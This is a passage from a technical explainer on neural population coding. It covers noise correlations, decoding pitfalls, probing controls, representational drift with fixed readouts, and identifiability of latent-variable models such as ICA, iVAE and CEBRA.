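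For two neurons with unit noise variance and noise correlation c, the inverse covariance matrix has 1/(1 − c²) on its diagonal and −c/(1 − c²) off it. The information then depends on the slopes:

| Slopes | Information | At c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, (1, 1) | 2/(1 + c) | 1.33 |
| Opposite, (1, −1) | 2/(1 − c) | 4 |
| One neuron flat, (1, 0) | 1/(1 − c²) | 1.33 |

Without correlation, the first two pairs would both give 2. When the slopes are equal, correlation hurts because a shared rise in firing looks just like a change in the stimulus. It helps when the slopes are opposite, because a change in the stimulus then moves the two neurons' firing in opposite directions while shared noise moves it in the same direction, so a readout that takes the difference cancels the shared noise. In the last row, an untuned neuron that shares noise with a tuned one raises the information from 1 to 1.33.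 The average size of correlations is therefore not enough to tell whether they help or hurt. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, a 2021 review, lists recordings from the retina and the cortex in which the structure of the correlations was beneficial.

### Noise that more neurons can't remove

Kohn and colleagues trace much of the interest in noise correlations to a 1994 experiment on the middle temporal area, where neurons respond to motion. Monkeys judged motion hardly better than the most sensitive single neuron recorded, although averaging over many neurons should have done much better. The researchers wanted to know why, and they found that neurons with similar tuning shared some of their noise.

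With N neurons that have equal slopes of 1, unit noise variance and the same correlation c between every pair, the information is

I = N / (1 + (N − 1)c).

For N = 100 and c = 0.1, this comes to about 9.2, compared with 100 for independent neurons. Another hundred neurons would add only 0.4, and the value would stay below 1/c = 10 however many were added, because averaging reduces each neuron's private noise but not the noise they share.

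This ceiling depends on the equal slopes. If half of the 100 neurons had a slope of −1, with the same correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the information would be N/(1 − c), or 111, and it would go on growing with N. In *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), Moreno-Bote and colleagues identified the kind of noise that no arrangement of weights can remove. They called it differential correlation, because the covariance between two neurons is proportional to the product of their tuning slopes:

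Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ.

If someone secretly tilts a striped image by a slightly different amount on every trial, the population's activity changes exactly as it does for a real change of tilt, so no readout can tell the two apart. Noise inside the brain with the same pattern has the same effect. If the population would carry information I₀ without this noise, it carries I₀/(1 + εI₀) with it, which cannot exceed 1/ε. The equal-slope example is the special case ε = c.

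Differential correlations are hard to detect because they can be tiny compared with correlations that don't limit information. Kohn and colleagues expect them in V1 because it has far more neurons than its input pathway but can't add to the information arriving from the retina.

Experimenters disagree about whether recordings show saturation. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports that noise correlations limit how well a linear decoder can discriminate between directions of motion. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) dispute such conclusions in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They reanalysed recordings from five mice that saw stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, with 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons recorded in each mouse. The noisiest directions in activity space overlapped with the signal, but enough of the signal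 lay along quieter directions for information to keep growing. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so doubling the number of neurons raised it by about 43 per cent.

Moosavi and colleagues also show that a saturating curve can fit a limited range of population sizes well even if information never saturates. They tested an earlier method, which keeps only a few dimensions of the activity, on simulated data with unlimited information, and it wrongly indicated a ceiling. Their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the patterns they fitted continue in much larger populations. They accept that the retina eventually imposes a limit, so the disagreement is about whether noise within V1 imposes a lower one.

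When a code is compared between days, the growth in accuracy as neurons are added matters more than the ceiling. A readout from 300 neurons on Friday may do worse than one from 500 on Monday even if the code hasn't changed, so the comparison should use the same number of neurons and trials for both days.

The information is also hard to calculate accurately. Inserting estimated slopes and covariances into the formula gives a value that is too high, because the formula counts estimation errors as signal. Kohn and colleagues describe a correction that works if there are more trials than neurons. With fewer trials, they recommend testing a decoder on held-out trials, which gives a lower bound. Simulating a population from the general trend of the measured correlations is risky, because the simulation can easily omit a small differential component and so greatly overstate the information in the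 real population.

Fisher information measures how well neural responses distinguish small changes around one stimulus, and correlations can affect coarser distinctions differently. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) simulated two neurons and found that differential correlations always lowered Fisher information. But sufficiently strong ones raised mutual information, which covers the full range of stimuli, unless the two neurons had identical tuning.

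### Good scores for bad reasons

A readout that fits its training trials perfectly may have learned only their noise. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they fit the readout on some trials, score it on the others, and then swap the groups. This works only if no information leaks from the training trials to the test trials. Calcium signals can cause a leak because they outlast the spikes that produce them. If an analyst assigns single video frames at random to the training and test sets, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training set from a fraction of a second earlier, when the mouse was in almost the same place. If accuracy drops when the analyst holds out whole laps of the maze instead, that is a sign of this leak.

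Selecting neurons before splitting the data also leaks information from the test trials into the analysis. If 5,000 simulated neurons fire at random and you pick the 20 that best separate two stimuli over 40 trials, a readout cross-validated on those 20 will score far above 50 per cent, even though the neurons carry no information about the stimuli. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including the selection, exposes the error because the score is still far above 50 per cent.

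A readout can also seem to reveal a code for one variable when the neurons encode another that is correlated with it. If a mouse slows down as it approaches the reward, its speed and position might have a correlation of 0.9. A perfect signal for speed would then account for 81 per cent of the variance in position. The apparent code for position disappears if the analyst compares only moments when the mouse ran at the same speed.

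In a language model, a word's position in the text can be a confound, like speed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activity vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a vector comes. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between vectors and labels. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't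 explain their scores.

### Readouts that do the work themselves

A powerful probe that can recognise each word could memorise the usual part of speech for each one. It would then tag new sentences well even if the language model had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with control tasks. They gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

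| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

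Control accuracy also depends on the network, because a probe can memorise words more easily when the network's activity makes them easy to recognise. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from word identity being easier to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trains a prompt to draw the tags out of the model. This method reached 74 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper concludes that accuracy on random tags can't be credited to the probe alone.

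*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring, instead of accuracy, how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activity vectors. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe and to correct its mistakes. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags needs a long description even if it is accurate. According to the paper, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size first.

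Researchers still use control tasks, but the name now covers different tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small sequence models, shuffled the labels among whole sequences. On a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, its control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent and its real probes at least 99.97. This is good evidence against leakage and effects of position. It doesn't show that the probe is too weak to do the task itself, because even a very powerful probe could not predict shuffled labels for new sequences. Hewitt and Liang's random tags do follow a rule that a probe could learn, since each word keeps its tag. To find out whether a probe is doing the computation, researchers can also apply it to an untrained network with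 the same architecture. If it does equally well there, training did not create what the probe reads.

### Weights are not tuning

A readout's weights do not show which neurons carry the variable, even when the readout works. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why, using examples that include one with two recording channels. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, the second averages 0 in both, and their noise is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the untuned second channel twice the weight of the first to cancel noise, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

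To recover the tuning, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activity, Σₓ:

a ∝ Σₓw.

The result, a, is called the activation pattern, and each entry is proportional to the covariance between a channel and the readout's estimate. In the example, the covariance matrix has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and the weights are (1, 2). The product is (2.67, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel follows the condition. For a single readout, the weights are guaranteed to be proportional to the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable. Regularisation can make the two differ more, since a penalty that favours zero weights may drop one of two nearly identical neurons.

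A neuron's decoding weight can change while its tuning stays the same, so weights alone can't show whether its tuning is unstable. Take two neurons with slopes of 1 and 0.5, unit noise variance and noise correlation c. The best weights are proportional to (1 − 0.5c, 0.5 − c). When c = 0, the second neuron has half the weight of the first. Its weight is zero at c = 0.5 and negative at c = 0.8. If these three correlations occurred on different days, a researcher comparing the weights might conclude that the second neuron had lost its tuning and then reversed it, when only the noise correlation had changed.

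### What a successful readout establishes

If a readout passes these checks, the recorded activity contains information about the variable that this kind of readout can extract. The readout's accuracy is a lower bound on how accurately the variable can be decoded, since more trials or a better-suited readout might improve it. Passing the checks does not show that every neuron with a large weight is tuned to the variable, that the same weights will work on another day, or that the network itself uses the information.

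A failed readout is harder to interpret than a successful one. The variable may be absent, or a linear readout may be unable to detect it, as when two neurons signal a task only by whether their activity matches. There may also be too few trials to fit the weights, or the recording may have missed the neurons that carry the variable. It can help to try a nonlinear readout and to check whether accuracy is still rising as trials and neurons are added, although neither can show what an unrecorded neuron was doing.

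## Test whether one fixed readout lasts

A readout that works on Monday's held-out trials may fail on Friday. To test this, researchers fit the readout once, freeze its weights and apply it to activity from other days. The number of neurons that have changed predicts the result poorly, because only some changes affect a frozen readout's output.

### Which changes matter

Suppose two neurons each fire one extra spike for each unit increase in a variable s, so that their tuning slopes are (1, 1), and a readout gives each neuron a weight of 0.5. When s rises by 1, the estimate rises by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, as it should. Weeks later the slopes are (1.5, 0.5). Both slopes have changed by 0.5, but the estimate still rises by 1. If the slopes had become (1.5, 1.0) instead, only one neuron would have changed, yet the estimate would rise by 1.25, 25 per cent too much.

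The harmful change, (0.5, 0), is the sum of (0.25, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). The first vector lies in the null space of the readout and has no effect on the estimate, so the second, which lies along the weights, causes the whole error. A shift in baseline firing affects the estimate in the same way. If the first neuron starts to fire two more spikes whatever the value of s, every estimate is too high by 1.

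A frozen readout can be less precise than a refitted one even when it has no systematic error. With slopes of (1.5, 0.5) and independent noise of variance 1 in each neuron, the frozen weights give an estimate with a variance of 0.5. Refitted weights of (0.6, 0.2) also avoid systematic error and reduce the variance to 0.4.

### From one day to all days

The simplest test is to fit a readout on one day and score it on the others. A fair test compares its score on each of those days with the score of a readout fitted to the same neurons that day. If a day's recording is blurred, both readouts will score poorly, so only the gap between them is evidence against the fixed readout.

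If Monday's readout fails on Friday, another fixed readout might still have worked on both days. Many sets of weights do almost equally well on Monday, and fitting to Monday's data alone yields the best one for that day only. The next test is therefore to fit a single set of weights to all the days together. In the example with slopes of (1, 1) on Monday and (1.5, 1.0) on Friday, the weights (0, 1) are exact on both days because they use only the neuron that didn't change. Ignoring the other neuron doubles Monday's noise variance from 0.5 to 1.

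Such a multi-day readout can exist even if the tuning on each day has nothing to do with the tuning the day before. In this simple setting, each day adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, so 100 neurons recorded on ten days usually allow many exact solutions. Most of these solutions would be very noisy, but the readout's accuracy still has to be compared with its accuracy on simulated drift. The fit also uses the correct answers from every day, so it can show that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone could have chosen them in advance. Fitting the weights to some days and scoring them on later ones would test that.

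If the multi-day readout falls short, researchers can ask how much the weights would have to change. They fit separate weights w_d for each day d, but penalise differences between successive days:

(1 − λ) Σ E_d(w_d) + λ Σ |w_{d+1} − w_d|².

Here E_d is the squared error on day d. Setting λ to 0 gives an independent readout for each day, and as λ approaches 1 the weights converge to a single readout. Intermediate values trace a curve of accuracy against weight change. In the two-neuron example, the smallest correction for slopes of (1.5, 1.0) moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.38, 0.42), a change of 20 per cent of their original length. A change of 28 per cent would reach the least noisy weights, (0.46, 0.31), but would lower the variance only from 0.33 to 0.31, so the smallest correction already gives most of the benefit.

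### Four mice in a T-maze

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) ran all three tests on Driscoll's recordings from the parietal cortex. They used linear readouts to estimate each mouse's position, speed and direction of view in a virtual maze 4.5 metres long. When they fitted and tested the readouts on recordings from the same day, the average errors were 47 centimetres, 9.6 centimetres per second and 13.8 degrees. Chance errors were about 1.5 metres, 20 to 25 centimetres per second and 20 to 30 degrees, so the readouts improved on chance much more for position than for direction.

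About ten well-chosen neurons gave good estimates on a given day, and accuracy stopped improving at 50 to 100. But the best neurons differed from day to day. At most 13 per cent of the cells in any mouse stayed in the more informative half throughout. That is well above chance, since random rankings would leave fewer than 1 per cent there after seven sessions. It is still low given that about 40 per cent of cells kept similar preferred locations, as the authors note in the published reviews of *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. They explain that a neuron's peak can stay in place while its activity away from the peak becomes less reliable, so a frozen weight may become unsuitable even if the preferred location is stable. Some of the turnover may also come from redundancy. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the procedure picks whichever is slightly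 better that day and ranks the other low.

Readouts fitted on one day did worse the further away the test day was, in either direction. A multi-day readout did better than this decline would suggest, recovering position, speed and direction in all four mice with slightly but significantly larger errors than the daily readouts.

One of the reviewers thought this success was close to a mathematical necessity. Because each neuron is active only part of the time, a readout fitted to all the days could use some neurons for Monday and others for Friday, even if no code lasted. Rule and colleagues replied with a simulation of random drift. They took the real activity from the first day, invented a variable that was a weighted sum of that activity plus noise, and changed the weights at random from one simulated day to the next. They matched the simulation to the real data in both accuracy within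 days and loss of accuracy between days. Multi-day readouts degraded faster in this simulation than in the mice. Sparse activity made the simulated readouts worse, because when only a handful of cells cover part of the maze, few others can compensate if those cells change.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The reviewer worried that a readout could draw on different active neurons on different days. The simulation doesn't allow this because it reuses the first day's activity, so the same neurons are active every day and only their relation to the variable changes. In another control, which does allow it, Rule and colleagues shuffled the neurons' identities separately for each session, and the multi-day readout did worse than on the real data. Turnover in the active neurons therefore can't explain all of the readout's success, though a milder turnover than a complete shuffle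 might explain part of it.

### Why the drift did so little harm

The direction of the drift helps to explain why a fixed readout lasted as well as it did. Rule and colleagues measured how closely the daily changes in average activity lined up with two sets of directions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. Alignment averaged 0.36 for the directions in which activity varied between trials at the same place in the maze, and 0.15 for the coding directions, which is low but still above chance.

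Drift along noisy directions tends to do less harm because a good readout already gives those directions little weight. For example, a readout that subtracts one neuron's activity from another's to cancel their shared noise also cancels any drift that raises both equally. The drift's overlap with the coding directions eventually degrades the readout, and here the real drift did more damage than a change in a random direction would have.

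Rule and colleagues then confined the simulated drift to a limited number of dimensions. In three of the four mice, the simulation matched the real multi-day readout when drift had between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total. If the activity of 114 neurons drifts in only 20 dimensions, the other 94 are stable, and a readout needs only one stable dimension that carries enough signal. The estimate is indirect because it comes from matching the performance of a readout, and Rule and colleagues accept that other kinds of structured drift could produce the same performance.

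A fixed readout still fell short of the daily ones. Letting its weights change by about 12 to 25 per cent per session was enough to match them. Rule and colleagues conclude that redundancy can compensate for much of the drift for a few days, but that the rest will eventually make any fixed linear readout fail.

The evidence for "eventually" is limited because the four mice contributed seven to ten sessions each, over 7 to 15 days, with only 101 to 146 neurons tracked throughout. The analysis also set the average of every signal to zero on each trial. This removes baseline shifts that a fixed readout in the brain would have to handle, so the figures could understate the problem.

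The small number of recorded neurons has the opposite effect. A cortical neuron typically receives at least ten times as many inputs, and each synapse has to change less when the adjustment is spread across more of them. A perfectly stable readout can also look unstable when some of its neurons are unrecorded. If we could record only the first neuron in the example above, whose slope rose from 1 to 1.5 while the other's fell to 0.5, its readout would become 50 per cent too large, although the pair's readout stayed exact. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) simulates a larger version of this problem. Its model network drifts only in ways that leave a fixed linear readout exact, yet the readout becomes hard to detect from part of the population. The need for weight changes in the recorded sample is therefore weaker evidence that a readout of the whole parietal cortex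 would need them.

### Updating the weights from errors

The penalised fit finds small weight changes by using the correct answers from all the days at once. A downstream circuit has to adjust as it goes along. One simple method is the least mean squares rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the latest error and the activity of that input:

w ← w + η(x − x̂)r,

where x is the true value, x̂ the estimate, r the activity and η the learning rate. Take the slopes of (1.5, 1.0) again. When x is 1, the activity is (1.5, 1.0) and the old weights give 1.25, an error of −0.25. With η = 0.1 the weights become (0.4625, 0.475) and the estimate falls to 1.17. Further repetitions bring it to 1. The rule is biologically plausible in one respect, since each synapse needs only its own input, its current weight and a shared error signal.

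The rule followed the drift in the parietal recordings with weight changes of about 10 per cent a day. Its error for position was within 3 per cent of the multi-day readout's in the mouse that Rule and colleagues describe in most detail, even though the rule had not seen the later days in advance. To do equally well on simulated random drift, the weights had to change by 93 per cent a day, and at 10 per cent the estimates were worse than guessing the average every time. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice, the necessary change fell below 4 per cent a day. That figure may be optimistic, because neurons in different animals share no noise and so form a more redundant population than the same number in one brain.

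The error signal is the weak point, because the rule in this test received the mouse's true position at every time point, about five times a second. A mouse that can see the maze may have a similar signal, but it's less clear what would correct the readout of a memory or a plan. Without feedback, the weights stay fixed while the code keeps changing. A high learning rate would correct the weights faster once feedback returned, but it would also make them fit noise.

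### Updating the weights without being told the answer

*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) proposes that a downstream neuron could use its own firing as the teaching signal. Suppose it fires at the reward because 20 of its inputs do, and five of them start responding elsewhere instead. The remaining 15 still make it fire at the reward, only less strongly. If the neuron now strengthens whichever inputs are active when it fires, it will also strengthen inputs that have recently begun to respond there. By the time the next five change, these new inputs are already helping to make the neuron fire at the reward.

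In the model, the neuron learns only when its firing varies too little or too much from place to place:

Δw ∝ δ(⟨r y⟩ − cw) − ρw.

Here y is the neuron's own firing, ⟨r y⟩ is the product of y and each input, averaged over all places, δ is the shortfall in variability, and c and ρ set how fast weights decay. The first term is Hebbian learning. Making it depend on δ also makes it homeostatic, meaning it acts to restore a normal level of activity. In the simulations, a neuron with homeostasis alone, which simply became more excitable, coped with small changes but shifted to a random new place after enough inputs had moved. With the combined rule, the neuron kept its original place through two complete turnovers of its 100 inputs.

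This rule also fails over longer periods, because the readout neurons converge on the few places that drive the most variation. Making them compete preserves a spread of preferences, but neurons can then swap preferences. The most durable versions add fixed connections among the readout neurons, which act as an internal model of how their activity should fit together. If one neuron's input has drifted, the others' activity helps correct it. Most of these simulations ran through ten complete turnovers of the input code.

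All this depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested together in an animal. The drift must be slow compared with the repairs, and the animal must revisit or mentally replay the whole range of places before too much has changed. The simulations sampled every place equally on each round. Rule and O'Leary also assume that the internal model already exists and does not drift. Even if these assumptions hold, the whole code can slowly rotate on a circular track, because the relations between neurons stay the same when every preferred place shifts by the same amount, a symmetry that a T-maze lacks.

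*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) examines the limits of any method that isn't given the correct answers. Its simulated decoder learns each neuron's preferred direction on the first day and afterwards receives only the neurons' activity. Neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together, so the decoder can use correlations between pairs to estimate how far apart their preferences are. It gets the absolute directions from the previous day's estimates. The method is meant as a best case, not as a description of the brain.

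Its success depended on how individual neurons drifted, even when comparing kinds of drift that would have made a frozen readout fail equally fast. If all the neurons shift slightly every day, each shift is easy to confuse with noise. If a few neurons jump to new preferences, they stop firing with their old partners and start firing with new ones, which is much easier to notice. In both cases, mistakes accumulated because each day's estimate built on the last. It lasted longer with larger populations because the number of neuron pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

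Real neurons show both kinds of change. In a rough fit, sudden jumps accounted for 74 per cent of the tuning changes in Driscoll's parietal recordings and 58 per cent in Marks and Goard's V1 recordings, where drift is slower. Micou and O'Leary had predicted more jumps where drift is faster. The difference fits that prediction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the two experiments used different tasks and different gaps between sessions.

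It is also uncertain whether the brain has readers as stable as Rule and O'Leary's proposal requires. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that neurons in the lateral septum, downstream of the hippocampus, have a comparatively stable code, as one would expect if they compensated for drift in their input. But in Peters and colleagues' mice, the code in the motor cortex drifted about as fast as the one in the visual cortex, so an area closely tied to movement isn't necessarily a stable reader.

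## Work out what the data can and cannot pin down

The readouts so far estimated variables that the experimenter had measured, such as a mouse's position. Often researchers don't know in advance which variables a population represents, so they look for latent variables, a small set of unobserved variables that account for the shared activity of many units. Different sets may account for the same recording equally well, so before naming the variables, it helps to know which of their properties the recording determines.

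A statistical model is identifiable if different parameters always predict different data. In symbols, if P_θ is the distribution of the data under parameters θ, then P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. For a real coin, enough tosses determine the only parameter, the probability of heads. But a computer could simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69 per cent heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. This model makes only the ratio μ/σ identifiable, so neither more tosses nor a better algorithm will recover μ and σ separately.

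Most useful models are identifiable only up to a class of transformations, which means that if two solutions fit equally well, some transformation in the class turns one into the other. For the simulated coin, the transformations multiply μ and σ by the same positive number. A claim about latent variables is safe if it stays true under every transformation in the class. If the class contains all rotations, we can still compare distances between states, but we can't say that a particular axis represents speed. If it contains all invertible linear maps, we can't compare distances either, but if a linear readout can extract a variable from one solution, a linear readout can extract it from all of them.

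### Axes and subspaces

Factor analysis, one of the oldest latent-variable models, describes the activity x of N neurons as

x = Λz + ε.

Here z holds k latent variables, each row of the matrix Λ gives one neuron's weights on them, and ε is noise that is independent across neurons. The latent variables are Gaussian and uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

Let R be any rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ = I. If we replace Λ by ΛR and z by Rᵀz, the predicted activity is the same, because ΛRRᵀz = Λz. The new latent variables are still Gaussian with covariance RᵀR = I, so they still meet the model's assumptions. The covariance of the activity is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ in both cases, where Ψ contains the noise variances. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so we couldn't tell Λ from ΛR even with an endless recording.

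For example, three neurons might follow two latent variables with these weights:

| | Original axes | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

On the original axes, neurons 1 and 2 each follow one latent variable and neuron 3 mixes both. On the rotated axes, neuron 3 follows one variable and neurons 1 and 2 each mix both. Whether neuron 3 is "mixed" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. With either choice, the shared part of the activity satisfies r₃ = r₁ + r₂, which defines the same plane in activity space.

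The example assumes the noise variances are known. If we had to estimate them as well, three neurons would be too few to determine even the plane, because they give six variances and covariances for a model with eight free numbers. Five neurons give 15 variances and covariances for a model with 14 free numbers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) usually gives the same axes every time, but those axes need not match anything in the brain. It finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles with the most remaining variance, and so on. With equal noise in the three neurons, it would choose the rotated axes, even if two separate inputs to the circuit had produced the activity in the way the original axes describe. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two properties.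 A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated fits give the same result, up to a stated class of transformations. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the variables that generated the data.

Rotation can also look like drift. If a researcher fits factor analysis separately to Monday's and Friday's recordings, neuron 3 may appear to follow one latent variable on Monday and two on Friday, even though no neuron has changed. Comparing the planes is safer, as is comparing the axes after fitting a map between the sessions.

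### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the ambiguity by assuming that the latent variables, usually called sources, are independent and not Gaussian. Its basic form, x = As, has as many sources as measured signals and no noise.

Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their joint values are the corners of a square. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the corners are at (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The rotated variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, just like the sources, so covariance can't distinguish the two pairs. But the rotated variables aren't independent, because when one is 1.41 the other must be 0. With Gaussian sources, the points would form a round cloud that looks the same on any axes.

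ICA can find the right axes because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. The average fourth power is 3 for a Gaussian variable with a variance of 1, 1 for each of the two sources above, and 2 for the rotated variables. An algorithm can therefore search for the rotation whose outputs are furthest from Gaussian.

ICA can't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. For example, doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves the data unchanged, so ICA can separate two sources but can't show which of them varies more.

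Independence is a strong assumption for variables that a brain might represent. ICA normally makes its outputs uncorrelated, so two outputs can't match both the speed and the position of a mouse that slows down near the reward, even if the neurons encode exactly those two variables.

Sparse sources, which are zero most of the time, offer a related solution. When only one source is active, the activity vector lies on a line through the origin, and each source has its own line. With enough such moments the lines reveal the directions, even if there are more sources than neurons, as in superposition. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning, the family of methods to which sparse autoencoders belong, closely resembles ICA, but allows noise and a larger number of components. (In practice, sparse autoencoders can learn different directions in different training runs.)

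### Curved mixtures

Place cells fire most partway along a track, so their activity is not a weighted sum of sources that include the animal's position. A more realistic model is x = f(s), where x is the activity, s is the sources, and f can be any smooth, invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that, in this model, assuming the sources are independent isn't enough to identify them. Their argument slightly generalises a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952.

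Suppose two neurons have firing rates x₁ and x₂. At each moment, we replace x₂ by its percentile among all moments with the same x₁. A rate of 10 might be at the 90th percentile when x₁ is low and at the 20th when x₁ is high. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every value of x₁, so the percentile is independent of x₁. We can also recover both rates from x₁ and the percentile, so the two qualify as a pair of independent sources. But the same procedure works if we start from x₂, or from x₁ + x₂, and every starting point gives a different pair. We can also rescale each variable to have any distribution, so assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer helps.

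A nonlinear method that treats a recording as an unordered collection of activity vectors therefore can't recover the sources without further assumptions. This applies to the ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a few latent variables and learns to reconstruct the data from them.

One solution is to use the order of the samples in time. If each source depends on its own past, then s₁ now must be independent of s₂ a second ago and at every other delay. The percentile construction guarantees independence only at the same moment. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, if the sources are sufficiently non-Gaussian and depend strongly enough on their past, the data determine everything about them except their order and a monotonic rescaling of each one.

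Another solution is to record a second variable u, such as a class label or the part of the session. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that the latent variables are independent at each value of u and that their distributions change with u. Suppose two Gaussian latent variables both have a variance of 1 early in a session, and one has a variance of 4 later. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the early distribution unchanged but gives the later one a covariance of magnitude 1.5, which contradicts the assumption of independence. If only their means had changed, the rotated variables would still have been independent and would have fitted the data equally well.

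Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception is general. When the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change, a linear ambiguity remains. In most other cases, the only remaining ambiguities are the order of the variables and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each. The proof requires that different latent states produce different average activity. With n latent variables and k changing parameters for each, it also requires at least nk + 1 suitably different values of u, so two Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change need five.

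Their method, iVAE, worked well in simulations that satisfied these assumptions. With 40 segments of 1,000 samples, its latent variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, whereas an ordinary VAE and two of its variants failed to recover them.

### What labels add to a recording

*Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020) adapts this approach to spike counts. Pi-VAE learns how the latent variables depend on a label and how each neuron's firing rate depends on the latent variables. Zhou and Wei applied it to 192 neurons in the premotor cortex of a monkey that reached in eight directions, with the direction as the label. Two of the four latent variables matched the spatial arrangement of the directions, and the other two followed the time course of the reach. A VAE without labels mixed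 direction and time in its latent variables.

The two models nevertheless fitted held-out activity almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −123.0 for pi-VAE and −123.4 for the VAE. Tuning curves alone scored −127.6. The difference between the first two scores was statistically reliable but tiny, whereas the models' plots of the latent variables looked very different. This is what we'd expect if the activity only weakly constrained the arrangement of the latent variables and the labels determined it.

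Zhou and Wei answer that the arrangement looked similar, though more diffuse, when they estimated the latent variables without giving the model the labels. But the model had already used the labels in training. The developers of a competing method ran a modified pi-VAE on rat recordings and found that leaving out the labels gave more entangled latent variables. They concluded that the labels strongly shape its output.

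Labels can't explain everything that pi-VAE found. In its analysis of neural recordings from a rat running along a 1.6-metre track, with position and direction as labels, one latent variable fluctuated about ten times a second around the value predicted from the labels. The local field potential, a separate measure of the combined electrical activity near the electrode, had a rhythm of the same frequency. Neither position nor direction contains such a rhythm, so the fluctuation must have come from the neurons.

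The theorem behind pi-VAE has a possible gap. Zhou and Wei present it as a direct generalisation of the iVAE result to Poisson spike counts. Spike counts are discrete, and Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their own claim about discrete data after finding an error in the proof. The gap may be repairable, since the distribution of Poisson counts determines the distribution of the underlying firing rates, which are continuous. Zhou and Wei also acknowledge that real recordings may violate the theorem's other assumptions, which are difficult to check without knowing the true latent variables.

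The competing method is CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, introduced as a form of nonlinear ICA that doesn't need a model of how spikes arise. It trains a network to place each activity vector in a low-dimensional space, called an embedding. For each reference moment, it picks a positive example, such as a moment when the animal was in nearly the same position, and several negative examples for contrast. The network then minimises

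−ψ₊ + log Σᵢ exp(ψᵢ),

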